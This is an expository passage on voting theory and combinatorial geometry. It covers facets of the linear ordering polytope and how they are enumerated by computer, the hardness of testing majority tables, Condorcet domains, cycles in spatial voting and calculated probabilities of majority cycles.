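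*Graphical Tests of Causality* (Baumeler, Tselentis and Wolf, 2025) applies the polytope's fence and ladder inequalities to communication between several parties. A referee picks an arrow of the 3-fence at random, and the party at its tail must send a random bit to the party at its head. Suppose the parties act one after another in an order that doesn't depend on the arrow. The receiver can learn the bit only if the sender acts first, and otherwise has to guess and is right half the time. Any order agrees with at most seven of the nine arrows, so the parties succeed with probability at most 7/9 + (2/9)(1/2) = 8/9. A higher success rate would show that they had no such order. The paper also presents new families of facets, but for polytopes that describe weaker assumptions about the order of events.

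In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) test, without a list of facets, whether a mixture of rankings fits observed choices. Their fastest method for pairwise data starts with a few rankings and finds the mixture of them that is closest to the data. It then looks for another ranking that would bring the mixture closer, and repeats this until no such ranking exists. To find the next ranking, it treats each ranking as a path from the empty set that adds one alternative at a time, so the best ranking is a shortest path. On a desktop computer with 32 GB of graphics memory, the method can handle up to 35 alternatives, and on pairwise data it is often at least 100 times faster than the best earlier method.

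When the data don't fit, the closest mixture also gives an inequality that they violate. For the poll at the start of this section, the closest realisable table has partner shares of about 51.1% and other a-over-b shares of about 8.9%, with the ties unchanged. The poll's three partner shares are each 3.9 percentage points higher than the table's, and its other six a-over-b shares are each 3.9 points lower. Dividing these differences by their common size gives 1 and −1, the coefficients of those shares in the 3-fence inequality.

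## Counting the facets by computer, and why no full list is expected

Mathematicians found the fence and ladder inequalities by hand, one family at a time, so they could not tell whether any facets were missing. For small n, a computer can settle this by deriving every facet from all n! rankings. Complete lists exist for up to seven alternatives. For eight, the known list of nearly 489 million facets may be complete. For large n, the theory of computation gives strong reasons to doubt that a usable list exists.

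### Eliminating the voters

The simplest method, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, treats the fraction of voters who hold each ranking as an unknown and removes these unknowns one at a time until only conditions on the majority shares remain.

Three alternatives are enough to see it work. Write x, y and z for p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A), and let b and c be the fractions of voters who rank BCA and CAB. The other four fractions follow from these:

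| Ranking | Fraction of voters |
|---|---|
| ABC | x + y + z − 1 − b − c |
| BCA | b |
| CAB | c |
| ACB | 1 + b − y − z |
| BAC | 1 + c − x − z |
| CBA | z − b − c |

The shares are realisable if some b and c make all six fractions nonnegative. This requires c to be at least 0 and at least x + z − 1, but at most x + y + z − 1 − b and at most z − b. A suitable c exists when neither lower limit exceeds either upper limit, which gives four conditions that no longer mention c:

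b ≤ x + y + z − 1, b ≤ z, b ≤ y, b ≤ 1 − x.

The table also requires b to be at least 0 and at least y + z − 1. Neither of these lower limits can exceed any of the four upper limits, which gives eight conditions on x, y and z alone. These conditions define the polytope's eight facets. For example, y + z − 1 ≤ 1 − x is the triangle inequality x + y + z ≤ 2.

With more alternatives, the number of comparisons grows at every step, and most of the resulting inequalities are redundant. The program runs out of memory unless it keeps deleting the redundant ones.

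### Six alternatives, and 360 missing facets

In *A Note on Small Linear-Ordering Polytopes*, Reinelt (1993) used a computer program to find all 910 facets for six alternatives. The list consists of 30 range conditions, 40 triangle inequalities, 120 3-fence inequalities and 720 Möbius ladder inequalities.

Cameron and colleagues give only 360 ladder inequalities, which would make 550 facets in total. The other 360 are the same ladders with every arrow reversed. In the eleven-arrow ladder on A to F from the previous section, A is the only alternative with five arrows, and three of them point away from it. After reversal only two do, so no renaming of the alternatives turns the ladder into its reverse. Swapping C with D and E with F leaves the ladder unchanged, so the 720 ways of naming the alternatives give 360 different ladders, and reversal gives 360 more. A reversed 3-fence is still a 3-fence,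 with the a's and b's swapped, so reversal adds no new 3-fences.

Facets that differ only in the names of the alternatives belong to the same class. The 910 facets fall into five classes, with 30, 40, 120, 360 and 360 members.

### Seven alternatives

Seven alternatives can be ranked in 5,040 ways, too many for Reinelt's program to handle directly. But the polytope looks the same from every vertex, because renaming the alternatives can turn any ranking into any other. So it is enough to find the facets that meet at one vertex, and this requires only the rankings joined to that vertex by an edge.

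Reinelt identified these with a theorem that Young published in 1978. It concerns the pairs of alternatives on which two rankings disagree. Two such pairs are linked if they share an alternative and the rankings agree on the order of the two alternatives they don't share. An edge joins the rankings exactly when the links connect all the pairs on which they disagree. For example, ABC and BCA disagree on the pairs AB and AC but agree that B is above C, so an edge joins them. ABC and CBA disagree on every pair, so there are no links and no edge.

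This left 1,042 neighbours, still too many. Reinelt split the problem into one piece for each edge at the vertex, but each piece took about two days on a workstation, so the whole job would have taken more than five years. Reinelt ran only the six pieces in which two adjacent alternatives change places, and found 87,472 facets. This would be the full number if every facet contains two rankings that differ by such a swap, which Reinelt thought likely but could not prove. SMAPO's *Linear ordering polytope*, an entry in Heidelberg University's online library of polytope descriptions, now lists the same number as the complete count.

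Grouping Reinelt's results by how many of the 5,040 rankings lie on each facet shows how unequal the facets are:

| Rankings on the facet | Number of facets |
|---|---|
| 2,520 | 112 |
| 126 | 6,720 |
| 104 | 20,160 |
| 67 | 40,320 |
| 44 | 10,080 |
| 28 | 10,080 |

The 112 facets in the first row are the range conditions and triangle inequalities. Reinelt took their size as a sign of their importance, and they do often suffice in practice. Most of the other facets were ladders of various shapes. Three types were new, and two of these were the first in which some arrows count double.

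### One symmetry more than there are alternatives

The polytope has more symmetries than renaming and reversal. Fiorini (2001), in *Determining the automorphism group of the linear ordering polytope*, proved that for n > 2 the full group is Z₂ × Sym(n+1). Z₂ corresponds to reversal, and Sym(n+1) contains all permutations of n + 1 objects, one more than the number of alternatives. These symmetries preserve which vertices lie on which faces, but not always lengths and angles.

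We can see where the extra object comes from by writing a ranking around a circle with a marker, *, between its end and its beginning, so that ABC becomes *ABC. Any circular arrangement of the n + 1 symbols gives a ranking when read from the marker, so permuting the symbols permutes the rankings. Permuting only the letters just renames them. Swapping the marker with A turns *ABC into A*BC, which reads BCA from the marker. This is the exchange from the previous section, in which the parts of the ranking above and below A change places.

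For n = 3, Fiorini's group has 2 × 4! = 48 members. Renaming and reversal account for only 12 of them. The eight facets form four opposite pairs. Three pairs are the upper and lower limits on the three shares, and the fourth is the two triangle inequalities. Renaming can permute the first three pairs but always leaves the triangle pair in place. Swapping the marker with A exchanges the triangle pair with the pair of limits on p(B,C). Renaming and this swap together produce all 24 permutations of the four pairs, and reversal, which swaps the two facets within every pair, doubles the total to 48. These are the symmetries of a regular octahedron, so the two faces made by cutting corners off the cube are combinatorially equivalent to the other six.

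For six alternatives, the exchanges merge the five classes into two. One contains the 70 range conditions and triangle inequalities, and the other contains the 840 fences and ladders.

### Eight alternatives

SMAPO's counts show how quickly the list grows. In the column "Classes with exchanges", two facets are in the same class if some combination of renaming and exchanges turns one into the other.

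| n | Rankings | Facets | Classes under renaming | Classes with exchanges | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 720 | 910 | 5 | 2 | complete |
| 7 | 5,040 | 87,472 | 27 | at least 6 | complete |
| 8 | 40,320 | 488,875,156 | 12,241 | 1,392 | conjectured complete |

The bound of six for n = 7 holds because the previous table lists six different numbers of rankings per facet, and a symmetry cannot change how many rankings (vertices) a facet contains. For n = 8, the average class under renaming has about 39,900 facets, close to the maximum of 8! = 40,320. Most facets therefore have almost no symmetry of their own, and renaming can hardly shorten the list any further.

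Adjacency decomposition is the method for lists of this size. A facet is itself a polytope, and it shares each of its own facets, or borders, with exactly one other facet of the original. The program starts with one facet, finds all its borders and uses each one to find the neighbouring facet. As *Bell Inequalities from Polyhedral Sampling* (2026) explains, it repeats the process on that neighbour only if it has not already found an equivalent facet. Finding the borders is the same kind of problem in one dimension fewer, so the program can call itself.

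The search proves that a list is complete if it explores every class, but facets with many vertices can be too large to explore. Thomas Christof and Reinelt had to leave out three classes when they applied the method to the cut polytope on eight points, which describes the ways of dividing the points of a network into two groups. *Enumeration of the facets of cut polytopes over some highly symmetric graphs* (2015) later explored them and found that the list was already complete.

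Their list for the linear ordering polytope, with 488,602,996 facets in 12,231 classes, turned out to be incomplete. In December 2014, SMAPO added ten classes, containing 272,160 facets, that the program PANDA had found. Lörwald and Reinelt (2015) describe PANDA, which runs adjacency decomposition in parallel. SMAPO's entry has not changed since, and there seems to be no later proof that the list is complete.

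### Why finding the best ranking is hard

The linear ordering problem, which is to find the best ranking for a table of pairwise weights, is NP-hard. If a method could solve it in time polynomial in n, a wide range of other problems that seem to have no such method could also be solved in polynomial time. This would mean that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The graphical inequalities of the previous section give a short proof. For a graph G, a ranking gains one point for each a above its partner and loses one for each a above a neighbouring vertex's b. The inequality for G limits this score to at most α(G), the size of the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. Some ranking always reaches this limit. Given a largest such set, one such ranking places the b's outside the set first, then the pairs inside it with each a directly above its partner, and then the a's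 outside it. Each pair inside the set earns a point, and no points are lost because no a is above a neighbouring vertex's b.

The best score therefore equals α(G), so a fast algorithm for the linear ordering problem would also give a fast way to compute α(G) for every graph, which is a classic NP-hard problem.

Finding a nearly optimal ranking can also be hard. Either a ranking or its reverse always agrees with at least half of the total weight, so it is easy to guarantee half. But Fagiolo, Baioletti and Santucci (2026) note in *Linear Ordering Problem* that the problem is also APX-complete. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a result arbitrarily close to the optimum.

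### Why membership is hard too

Chang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a table of majority shares is realisable is NP-hard, as is finding a best ranking, even though the answer is only a yes or a no. Earlier papers had mentioned this result, but Chang and colleagues know of no previous detailed proof.

Their proof uses a general equivalence between testing membership and optimising. Suppose we had a fast membership test. Given an impossible table, we could follow a straight line from it towards the centre of the polytope and use the test to find where the line enters. More tests around that point would reveal an inequality that the table violates. The ellipsoid method can use such inequalities to find an optimum. It keeps an ellipsoid around the best point, and each inequality cuts part of the ellipsoid away, so that a smaller one can replace it. The number of steps grows only polynomially,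 so a fast membership test would let us solve the linear ordering problem quickly. Most of the proof consists of checking that the polytope meets the technical conditions for this equivalence.

The length of a complete list of facets therefore cannot grow only polynomially unless P = NP, because one could test membership quickly by checking every inequality on a short list. A long list could still be useful if there were a fast way to search it for a violated inequality, but that search would also be a fast membership test.

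Suppose we ask only that anyone can quickly verify that a given inequality belongs on the list. Then there would be a short proof of whether a table is realisable, whichever the answer. A realisable table already has one, because n(n−1)/2 + 1 weighted rankings are enough to produce it. For an impossible table, the proof would be an inequality on the list that it violates. Since the membership problem is NP-hard, this would imply NP = coNP, which most computer scientists also doubt. The graphical inequalities illustrate the difficulty, since verifying the right-hand side means verifying α(G).

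The difficulty comes partly from having data only on pairs. If we also know how often voters would choose each alternative from every larger set, the possible tables of these frequencies form the multiple choice polytope. *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022) gives its number of facets as 2n(2ⁿ⁻² − 1) for n ≥ 4, which is 1,008 for eight alternatives. Keeping only the data on pairs projects this polytope onto the linear ordering polytope, which has at least 488,875,156 facets for eight alternatives.

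### Testing a table in practice

For small n, the practical way to test a table of majority shares is with a linear programme, which searches for nonnegative numbers that satisfy linear equations. Six alternatives need 720 unknowns, one for the weight of each ranking. Fifteen equations match the majority shares, and one more makes the weights sum to 1. If there is no solution, the solver can return an inequality that the table violates, without anyone having to check the 910 facets.

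This stops working when n! becomes too large. Chang and colleagues calculate that storing all the rankings of 13 alternatives takes about 60.7 gigabytes, at one bit per pairwise comparison. Their method avoids this by using column generation, described in the previous section, to add one ranking at a time. But each search for the next ranking is itself a linear ordering problem.

Chang and colleagues timed their method on random tables, which lay outside the polytope, and on tables halfway between these and the centre, which were also outside:

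| n | Random table, new method | Random table, best earlier method | Halfway table, new method | Halfway table, best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.3 seconds | 2 minutes | 0.8 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 30 | 15 seconds | 58 minutes | 51 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| 35 | 12 minutes | 55 hours | 2 hours | over 7 days |

Every method took less than 15 seconds at the centre itself, and an earlier method was faster than the new one from n = 30 on. The new method makes far better use of the hardware, but the memory it requires still roughly doubles with each extra alternative.

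These programs compute the distance to the polytope only to within a tolerance, so a table very slightly outside could be mistaken for a realisable one. But they also give a lower bound on the distance, and a bound above zero shows that the table is not realisable. Speed matters because a statistical test may repeat the calculation thousands of times. For a data set on 25 options that included choices from sets of three, 10,000 repetitions took 57 hours with the best earlier method and 25 minutes with the new one.

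Cutting planes approximate the polytope from outside. *A Cutting Plane Algorithm for the Linear Ordering Problem* (Grötschel, Jünger and Reinelt, 1984) introduced this approach to the problem. The algorithm finds the best point that satisfies a few known inequalities. If that point is not a ranking, the algorithm looks for known facets that exclude it, adds them and solves again. When it finds no more, it splits the problem into two cases, one for each order of some pair, and continues with each separately.

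A table that violates any known inequality is impossible, but a table that satisfies them all is guaranteed to be realisable only if the list of inequalities is complete.

### How much the known inequalities can help

Adding more known inequalities does not always bring the bound close to the true optimum. Only the difference between the two weights on a pair affects which ranking is best, so we can keep one weighted arrow per pair. Giving every arrow a share of 2/3 satisfies all the triangle and fence inequalities. The k² arrows of a fence have shares that sum to at most 2k²/3, which is always below the limit of k² − k + 1. A ladder of k cycles, in which neighbouring cycles share one arrow, has at least 2k arrows. The shares against these arrows therefore sum to at least 2k/3, and the ladder inequality requires only (k+1)/2.

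A bound from these inequalities is therefore at least two thirds of the total weight. In almost every large tournament, the best ranking agrees with only slightly more than half of the arrows, so the bound is about a third too high.

Goemans and Hall studied this weakness in their 1996 paper *The strongest facets of the acyclic subgraph polytope are unknown*, measuring how far an inequality can lower the trivial bound, the total weight. A complete description can lower it by a factor of 2, but nearly all the inequalities known at the time could lower it by a factor of only slightly more than 3/2. Paley tournaments, which they used in their proofs, show that stronger inequalities exist. With 43 alternatives, no ranking agrees with more than 60.1% of a Paley tournament's arrows, which rules out a share of 2/3 on every arrow.

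In 2001, Newman and Vempala studied the worst ratio between the bound and the true optimum. This ratio never exceeds 2, because some ranking always gets at least half of the weight. They proved that it can get arbitrarily close to 2 with the triangle inequalities alone, and even after every fence inequality is added. With the Möbius ladder inequalities, the worst ratio is still at least 33/17, or about 1.94.

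### What has been solved by 2026

Real tables are often much easier than these worst cases. Fagiolo and colleagues list the 685 standard test problems, of which integer programming has solved 206 with a proof that the ranking is optimal. The main groups are:

| Kind of table | Alternatives | Problems | Proved optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic input–output tables, 1959–1979 | 44–79 | 50 | 50 |
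| Random weights, larger in one direction | 40–50 | 90 | 71 |
| The same, with some weights set to zero | 100–250 | 30 | 30 |
| Uniform random weights from a small range | 100–500 | 100 | 0 |
| Pairwise counts from random rankings | 100–200 | 75 | 0 |
| Enlarged input–output tables | 150–1,000 | 278 | 0 |

Difficulty does not depend on size alone, since some problems with 250 alternatives have been solved and some with 50 have not. Zeros make a table easier to solve, while weights from a narrow range make it harder. The triangle inequalities are not always enough, even for economic tables. *Linear Ordering Problem* (Martí, Reinelt and Duarte, 2009) describes a group of tables drawn from American data for 1979 that need further inequalities.

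The 75 tables of pairwise counts are the closest to elections. Each comes from voters who rank the alternatives at random, with half as many voters as alternatives, and the best ranking is the one Kemeny's rule would choose. No one has proved that any ranking is optimal for any of these tables, even the smallest, which has only 50 voters and 100 alternatives.

Even when a ranking is proved optimal, others may be equally good. Fagiolo and colleagues report that all 50 of the original input–output tables have more than one best ranking, and that 21 of them have more than 500,000.

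## Sets of rankings that never produce a cycle

Some restrictions on voters' rankings rule out majority cycles, no matter how many voters hold each permitted ranking. The best-known one applies when the alternatives lie on a line, such as tax rates from low to high or candidates from left to right.

### Alternatives on a line

Rankings are single-peaked if the alternatives can be arranged on a line so that every voter prefers the nearer of any two alternatives on the same side of their favourite. A voter whose favourite tax rate is 20% may put either 10% or 30% second, but can't prefer 40% to 30%.

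In Condorcet's opening example of sixty voters, C wins despite having the fewest first places. The rankings are single-peaked on a line with C between A and B, because nobody ranks C last. From left to right, 23 voters favour A, 18 favour C and 19 favour B, so the two middle voters, the 30th and 31st, both favour C.

Black proved that if the rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the middle voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner. To prove this result, known as the median voter theorem, sort the voters by the position of their favourites, and let M be the middle voter's favourite. Take any alternative X to the right of M. The middle voter and everyone further left have favourites at M or to its left, so they all prefer M to X, and they are a majority. The same argument works for alternatives to the left of M.

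The alternatives below M don't form a cycle either. If we delete M from every ranking, the rankings are still single-peaked on the same line, so the remaining alternatives also have a Condorcet winner. Repeating this orders all the alternatives so that each beats every one below it.

Single-peakedness excludes most rankings. A voter must put one end of the line last, then one end of what remains second to last, and so on. The voter has two choices at each step until one alternative is left, so a line of n alternatives allows 2ⁿ⁻¹ single-peaked rankings. That is 8 of the 24 rankings of four alternatives, but only 512 of the 3.6 million rankings of ten.

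### The general condition

Some sets of rankings prevent cycles without relying on a line. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Any two majorities share a voter, so someone prefers both A to B and B to C, and therefore ranks them ABC. For the same reason, someone ranks them BCA and someone ranks them CAB. A three-way cycle therefore requires all three rankings of the basic example. As Akello-Egwell and colleagues recount, Benjamin Ward proved in 1965 that a set of rankings never produces a cycle exactly when it contains no copy of that example on any three alternatives.

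In 1966, Amartya Sen published an equivalent condition, known as value restriction, that is often easier to check. It requires that among any three alternatives, there is one that no voter ranks first, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB violate it, because each alternative comes first once, second once and last once.

The two conditions are equivalent because a safe set must lack at least one of ABC, BCA and CAB, and at least one of the reverse cycle's rankings, ACB, CBA and BAC. There are nine ways to choose one missing ranking from each group, and in each case one alternative never takes a particular position. If ABC and ACB are missing, for example, nobody ranks A first. If ABC and CBA are missing, nobody ranks B second.

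| Condition | Rankings that remain | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| B never last | ABC, BAC, BCA, CBA | Single-peaked, with B in the middle of the line |
| B never first | ABC, ACB, CAB, CBA | Single-dipped: support rises on both sides of each voter's least favourite |
| B never second | ACB, CAB, BAC, BCA | Group-separable: A and C stay together, with B above or below both |

In the last row, everyone who prefers B to A also prefers B to C, so B beats both or loses to both.

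With more than three alternatives, checking every set of three is enough, because any cycle in a tournament contains a three-way cycle. A safe set also cannot produce a cycle with an even number of voters, because removing any one voter would leave the same cycle among an odd number.

A particular election can avoid a cycle without value restriction. In the 11-voter example, all three rankings of the basic cycle remain after the single switch that makes A the Condorcet winner. Value restriction is necessary only if a set of rankings must avoid a cycle no matter how many voters hold each ranking.

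A different restriction guarantees a winner but not a consistent ranking. Suppose the alternatives form a star, with D at the centre and the others at the ends of separate branches, and every voter ranks D first or second. If more than half of the voters have the same favourite, that favourite wins. Otherwise D beats every rival, because only voters who rank a rival first prefer that rival to D. The earlier profile ADBC, BDCA, CDAB fits this star, and D wins while A, B and C form a cycle. Faliszewski and colleagues describe the general version, in which the alternatives form any tree (a network without loops).

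### How many rankings a safe set can contain

A Condorcet domain is a set of rankings that gives transitive majority preferences whenever an odd number of voters all choose their rankings from it. Any three alternatives can appear in at most four of their six possible orders, but it is hard to work out how many complete rankings can satisfy the restrictions on every set of three at once.

In 1978 Johnson conjectured that no Condorcet domain has more than 2ⁿ⁻¹ rankings, the size of the single-peaked domain. This fails with only four alternatives, where the following nine rankings are safe:

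ABCD, ACBD, ACDB, CABD, CADB, CDAB, CDBA, DCAB, DCBA.

Peter Fishburn's alternating scheme numbers the alternatives and, in every set of three, restricts the one with the middle number. If that number is even, the alternative never ranks first among the three, and if it is odd, the alternative never ranks last. With four alternatives A, B, C and D, numbered in that order, B never ranks first among A, B and C or among A, B and D, and C never ranks last among A, C and D or among B, C and D. Four is the smallest number of alternatives for which the scheme allows more rankings than the single-peaked domain.

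The maximum size of a Condorcet domain is known exactly only up to eight alternatives. *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* (Karpov, Markström and colleagues, 2026) gives the current best lower bounds.

| n | All rankings | Single-peaked | Fishburn's scheme | Largest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 720 | 32 | 45 | 45 |
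| 7 | 5,040 | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 128 | 222 | 224 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 256 | 488 | 492 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 | 1,069 | 1,104 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 524,288 | 2,115,186 | 3,155,366 |

In 2023 Akello-Egwell and colleagues listed every maximal domain, meaning one to which no ranking can be added without allowing a cycle, for up to seven alternatives. There are 171,870,480 for seven, not counting renamings of the alternatives, and the largest has 100 rankings. Leedham-Green, Markström and Riis (2023), in *The Largest Condorcet Domain on 8 Alternatives*, used a supercomputer to show that the maximum for eight is 224 rankings, two more than Fishburn's scheme gives. For ten alternatives, *A heuristic search algorithm for discovering large Condorcet domains* (2023) raised the record to 1,082, which Karpov and colleagues have since passed.

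One search builds a domain on n + 1 alternatives from two large domains on n alternatives that agree on the n − 1 they share. Only the sets of three that contain both unshared alternatives then need a condition. This improved on the largest known domains for every n from 9 to 20, and an earlier construction extended the improvement to n = 25.

The new domains also give a lower bound on how fast the maximum size grows. Fishburn's replacement scheme replaces one alternative in a domain with a block of new ones, ordered by any ranking from a second domain. The size of the resulting domain is the product of the two original sizes. Repeating this with the 20-alternative record domain multiplies the size by 3,155,366 for every 19 alternatives added, or by about 2.1981 for each one. *Bipartite peak-pit domains* (2023) had reached 2.1973 with a more regular construction. Ran Raz proved in 2000 that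 the maximum size for n alternatives is at most cⁿ for some constant c. Since the total number of rankings, n!, grows faster than that, the share contained in even the largest domain approaches zero as n increases.

The size of a domain is a poor measure of how much freedom it gives voters, though that freedom is a common reason for seeking large domains. In the 224-ranking domain, only four of the eight alternatives are ever ranked first. In the record domains for 20 alternatives, only five or six are. By contrast, every alternative is ranked first at least once in the single-peaked domain. Puppe and Slinko (2024), in *Maximal Condorcet domains. A further progress report*, describe it as the only maximal domain that has this property, contains two exactly opposite rankings, and is connected. A domain is connected if swapping neighbouring alternatives can turn any of its rankings into any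 other without leaving the domain.

Faliszewski and colleagues measure a domain's diversity by how many such swaps it takes, on average, to turn a random ranking into the nearest permitted one. Across all 256,895 maximal domains on six alternatives, diversity had a correlation of only 0.345 with size, but 0.714 with the number of "never second" conditions. The most diverse domain has 32 rankings, while the largest has 45. Every voter in the most diverse domain ranks one particular alternative first or last, a second particular alternative first or last among the rest, and so on.

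Peak-pit domains use only "never first" and "never last" conditions. A maximal domain is connected exactly when it is peak-pit. *Coxeter Condorcet Domains* (Gao and Peng, 2026) simplifies a recent proof of this result and extends the result from rankings to other systems of symmetries. Faliszewski and colleagues suggest that connected domains are less diverse because their rankings occupy a smaller part of the space of all rankings.

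### Policies with two or more dimensions

Black's argument fails when policies vary in more than one way, for example in both taxation and defence spending. In the standard spatial model, each policy is a point, and each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever policy is nearer to it.

Suppose three voters have ideal points at (0, 0), (40, 0) and (0, 40), and the status quo is (10, 10). In the table, each policy beats the one above it by two votes to one.

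| Policy | Distance from voter 1 | Distance from voter 2 | Distance from voter 3 | Voters who prefer it to the policy above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 14.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 | – |
| (29, 29) | 41.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 2 and 3 |
| (29, −28) | 40.3 | 30.1 | 73.9 | 1 and 2 |
| (−28, −28) | 39.6 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 1 and 3 |
| (67, 67) | 94.8 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 2 and 3 |

After four votes, the group has reached a policy that every voter likes less than the original. A vote between (67, 67) and (10, 10) would complete the cycle.

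Each step moves the policy almost to its mirror image across the line through two voters' ideal points. Those two voters gain slightly, however much the third loses. Further reflections can move the policy as far out as we like.

With an odd number of voters, a policy is unbeaten only if it lies on every median line, meaning every line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. If no two ideal points coincide, this requires what Miller (2014) calls Plott symmetry in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, where one voter's ideal point is at the policy and the others form pairs in exactly opposite directions from it. Even a tiny shift in one voter's ideal point can break this symmetry.

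Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if voters judge policies by distance and every policy can be beaten, the cycles spread everywhere. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extended the result to much more general preferences and showed that a chain of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other. The later theorem assumes that utilities are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally.

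Norman Schofield's related 1978 theorem is about policies that move continuously instead of jumping. Miller warns against confusing the two theorems, because in two dimensions continuous movement keeps the policy essentially within the region where no change would please everyone. For the path in the table, that region is the triangle formed by the ideal points, and the first jump leaves it.

### Why the theorem may not describe real votes

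McKelvey's result implies that someone who controls the agenda could obtain almost any outcome. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that the agenda setter would have to know everyone's preferences and be free to make many proposals, while the voters would have to support even tiny improvements and never vote strategically. If the status quo enters the last vote, as parliamentary procedure usually requires, the setter can achieve only policies that beat it directly.

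Moving outward is slow when the median lines nearly meet. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line, and one vote can increase the policy's distance from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. In the three-voter example the radius is about 11.7, so each vote can add at most 23.4 to that distance. If the yolk were much smaller, reaching an extreme policy would take too many votes to be practical.

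A finite list of candidates may also leave out policies that a cycle needs. In the example, if (29, 29) is not on the ballot, (10, 10) beats each of the other three policies and is the Condorcet winner. Cycles are still possible with a finite list, since even three candidates in a plane can form one.

*The Instability of Instability* (Tovey, 1991) shows that an unbeaten policy can be likely in a large electorate if the model includes a little friction. For example, voters might reject any change that brings them less than some small gain, or proposals might have to lie on a grid, like tax rates in whole percentages. However small the friction, the probability of an unbeaten policy approaches 1 as the electorate grows, provided that the voters are a random sample from a centred distribution. A distribution is centred if every line that misses the centre has less than half of the population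 on the side away from the centre. In more than two dimensions, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents replace lines.

A rival to the central policy must attract voters who gain more than the minimum from switching. In a centred population, fewer than half of voters do, and a large sample will closely reflect that proportion. Without this friction, Tovey proves that the probability of an unbeaten policy tends to zero as the electorate grows, even with an even number of voters in two dimensions, the one case earlier theorems had left open. The probability is already below 1% with 22 voters.

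The argument is weak where it assumes that the population is centred. If 999,999 voters divide evenly among the three ideal points in the example, every majority in the table is still two to one, so a large population alone does not prevent the cycle. In *The almost surely shrinking yolk*, Tovey (2010) proves that the yolk of a random sample shrinks to a point if the population is strictly centred, but otherwise it need not. In the 1991 paper, Tovey doubted that real populations are perfectly centred and showed that stability is still possible with some imbalance if the friction is large enough. For example, if voters demand a minimum gain, it is enough for that gain to exceed the radius of the population's yolk.

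## Calculated probabilities of a cycle

In the impartial culture model, every voter independently draws one of the n! rankings of n alternatives with equal probability. With three alternatives, the probability of a majority cycle is 5.6% for three voters and approaches 8.8% as the number of voters grows. This probability rises quickly with the number of alternatives. Real voters do not behave this way, but the model is simple enough to give exact results, and most of the theory starts from it.

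### Three alternatives

Three voters can choose among six rankings in 6³ = 216 equally likely ways. A cycle requires one voter each for ABC, BCA and CAB, or one each for the three reversed rankings. The voters can divide each set of three rankings among themselves in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles are cyclic, a probability of 1 in 18.

With more voters it is easier to count the profiles that have a winner. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, do this with a polynomial. To find the probability that C wins, we only need to know whether each voter prefers A to C and whether the voter prefers B to C. Let x mark the first preference and y the second. Two of the six rankings put neither A nor B above C, one puts only A above C, one puts only B there, and two put both, which gives

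(2 + x + y + 2xy)/6.

In the Nth power of this polynomial, the coefficient of xⁱyʲ is the probability that exactly i of N voters prefer A to C and exactly j prefer B to C. C is the Condorcet winner if i and j are both below N/2. For three voters, those terms are (8 + 12x + 12y + 36xy)/216, so C wins in 68 of the 216 profiles. A and B also win in 68 each, so 204 profiles have a winner and the remaining 12 are cycles.

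Harrison-Trainor tabulates the results for larger odd electorates:

| Voters | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 15 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a cycle | 5.56% | 6.94% | 7.50% | 7.80% | 7.98% | 8.20% | 8.77% |

### The limit for many voters

Each voter gets three scores, for A over B, B over C and C over A. Each score is +1 if the voter has that preference and −1 if not. The first two scores agree for the rankings ABC and CBA and disagree for the other four, so their product averages (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3 over the six rankings, as does the product of each other pair. Each of the three margins is the sum of the N voters' scores on that comparison. By the central limit theorem, the margins divided by √N approach a joint normal distribution as N grows, in which any two have correlation −1/3.

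Two such normal variables have opposite signs with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle whose cosine is their correlation. They behave like the positions of a random point along two directions that are θ apart, where the point comes from a circular cloud around the centre of a plane. The positions have opposite signs when the point falls in either of two opposite wedges, each of angle θ. For a correlation of −1/3, the angle is about 109.5°, so two of the majorities around the cycle disagree with probability 60.8%.

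The three signs either all agree, which is a cycle, or one differs from the other two, in which case exactly two of the three pairs disagree. The average number of disagreeing pairs, 3θ/π, is therefore twice the probability that there is no cycle. This gives

probability of a cycle = 1 − 3θ/(2π) = 0.0877.

*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) expresses the same count as a formula for any odd N. The probability of a cycle is (1 + 3E)/4, where E is the average product of the signs of two majorities. With a single voter, E is −1/3 and a cycle is impossible. As the electorate grows, E approaches about −0.216. Guilbaud published the limit in 1952 but, according to Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari's *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, did not explain how he found it.

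The limit is far below 25%, the share of the eight tournaments that are cyclic. Harrison-Trainor explains this by splitting the margins into a cyclic part and a remainder, as Zwicker did. The scaled margins have variance 1/3 along each cyclic direction and (n + 1)/3 along each direction of the remainder. With three alternatives (n = 3), the remainder therefore has four times the variance in each of its directions and usually outweighs the cyclic part.

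Margins in this model are typically about √N votes for N voters. With a million voters, that is about a thousand votes, or 50.05% for the winner, so the model's cycles in large electorates come from contests that are nearly tied.

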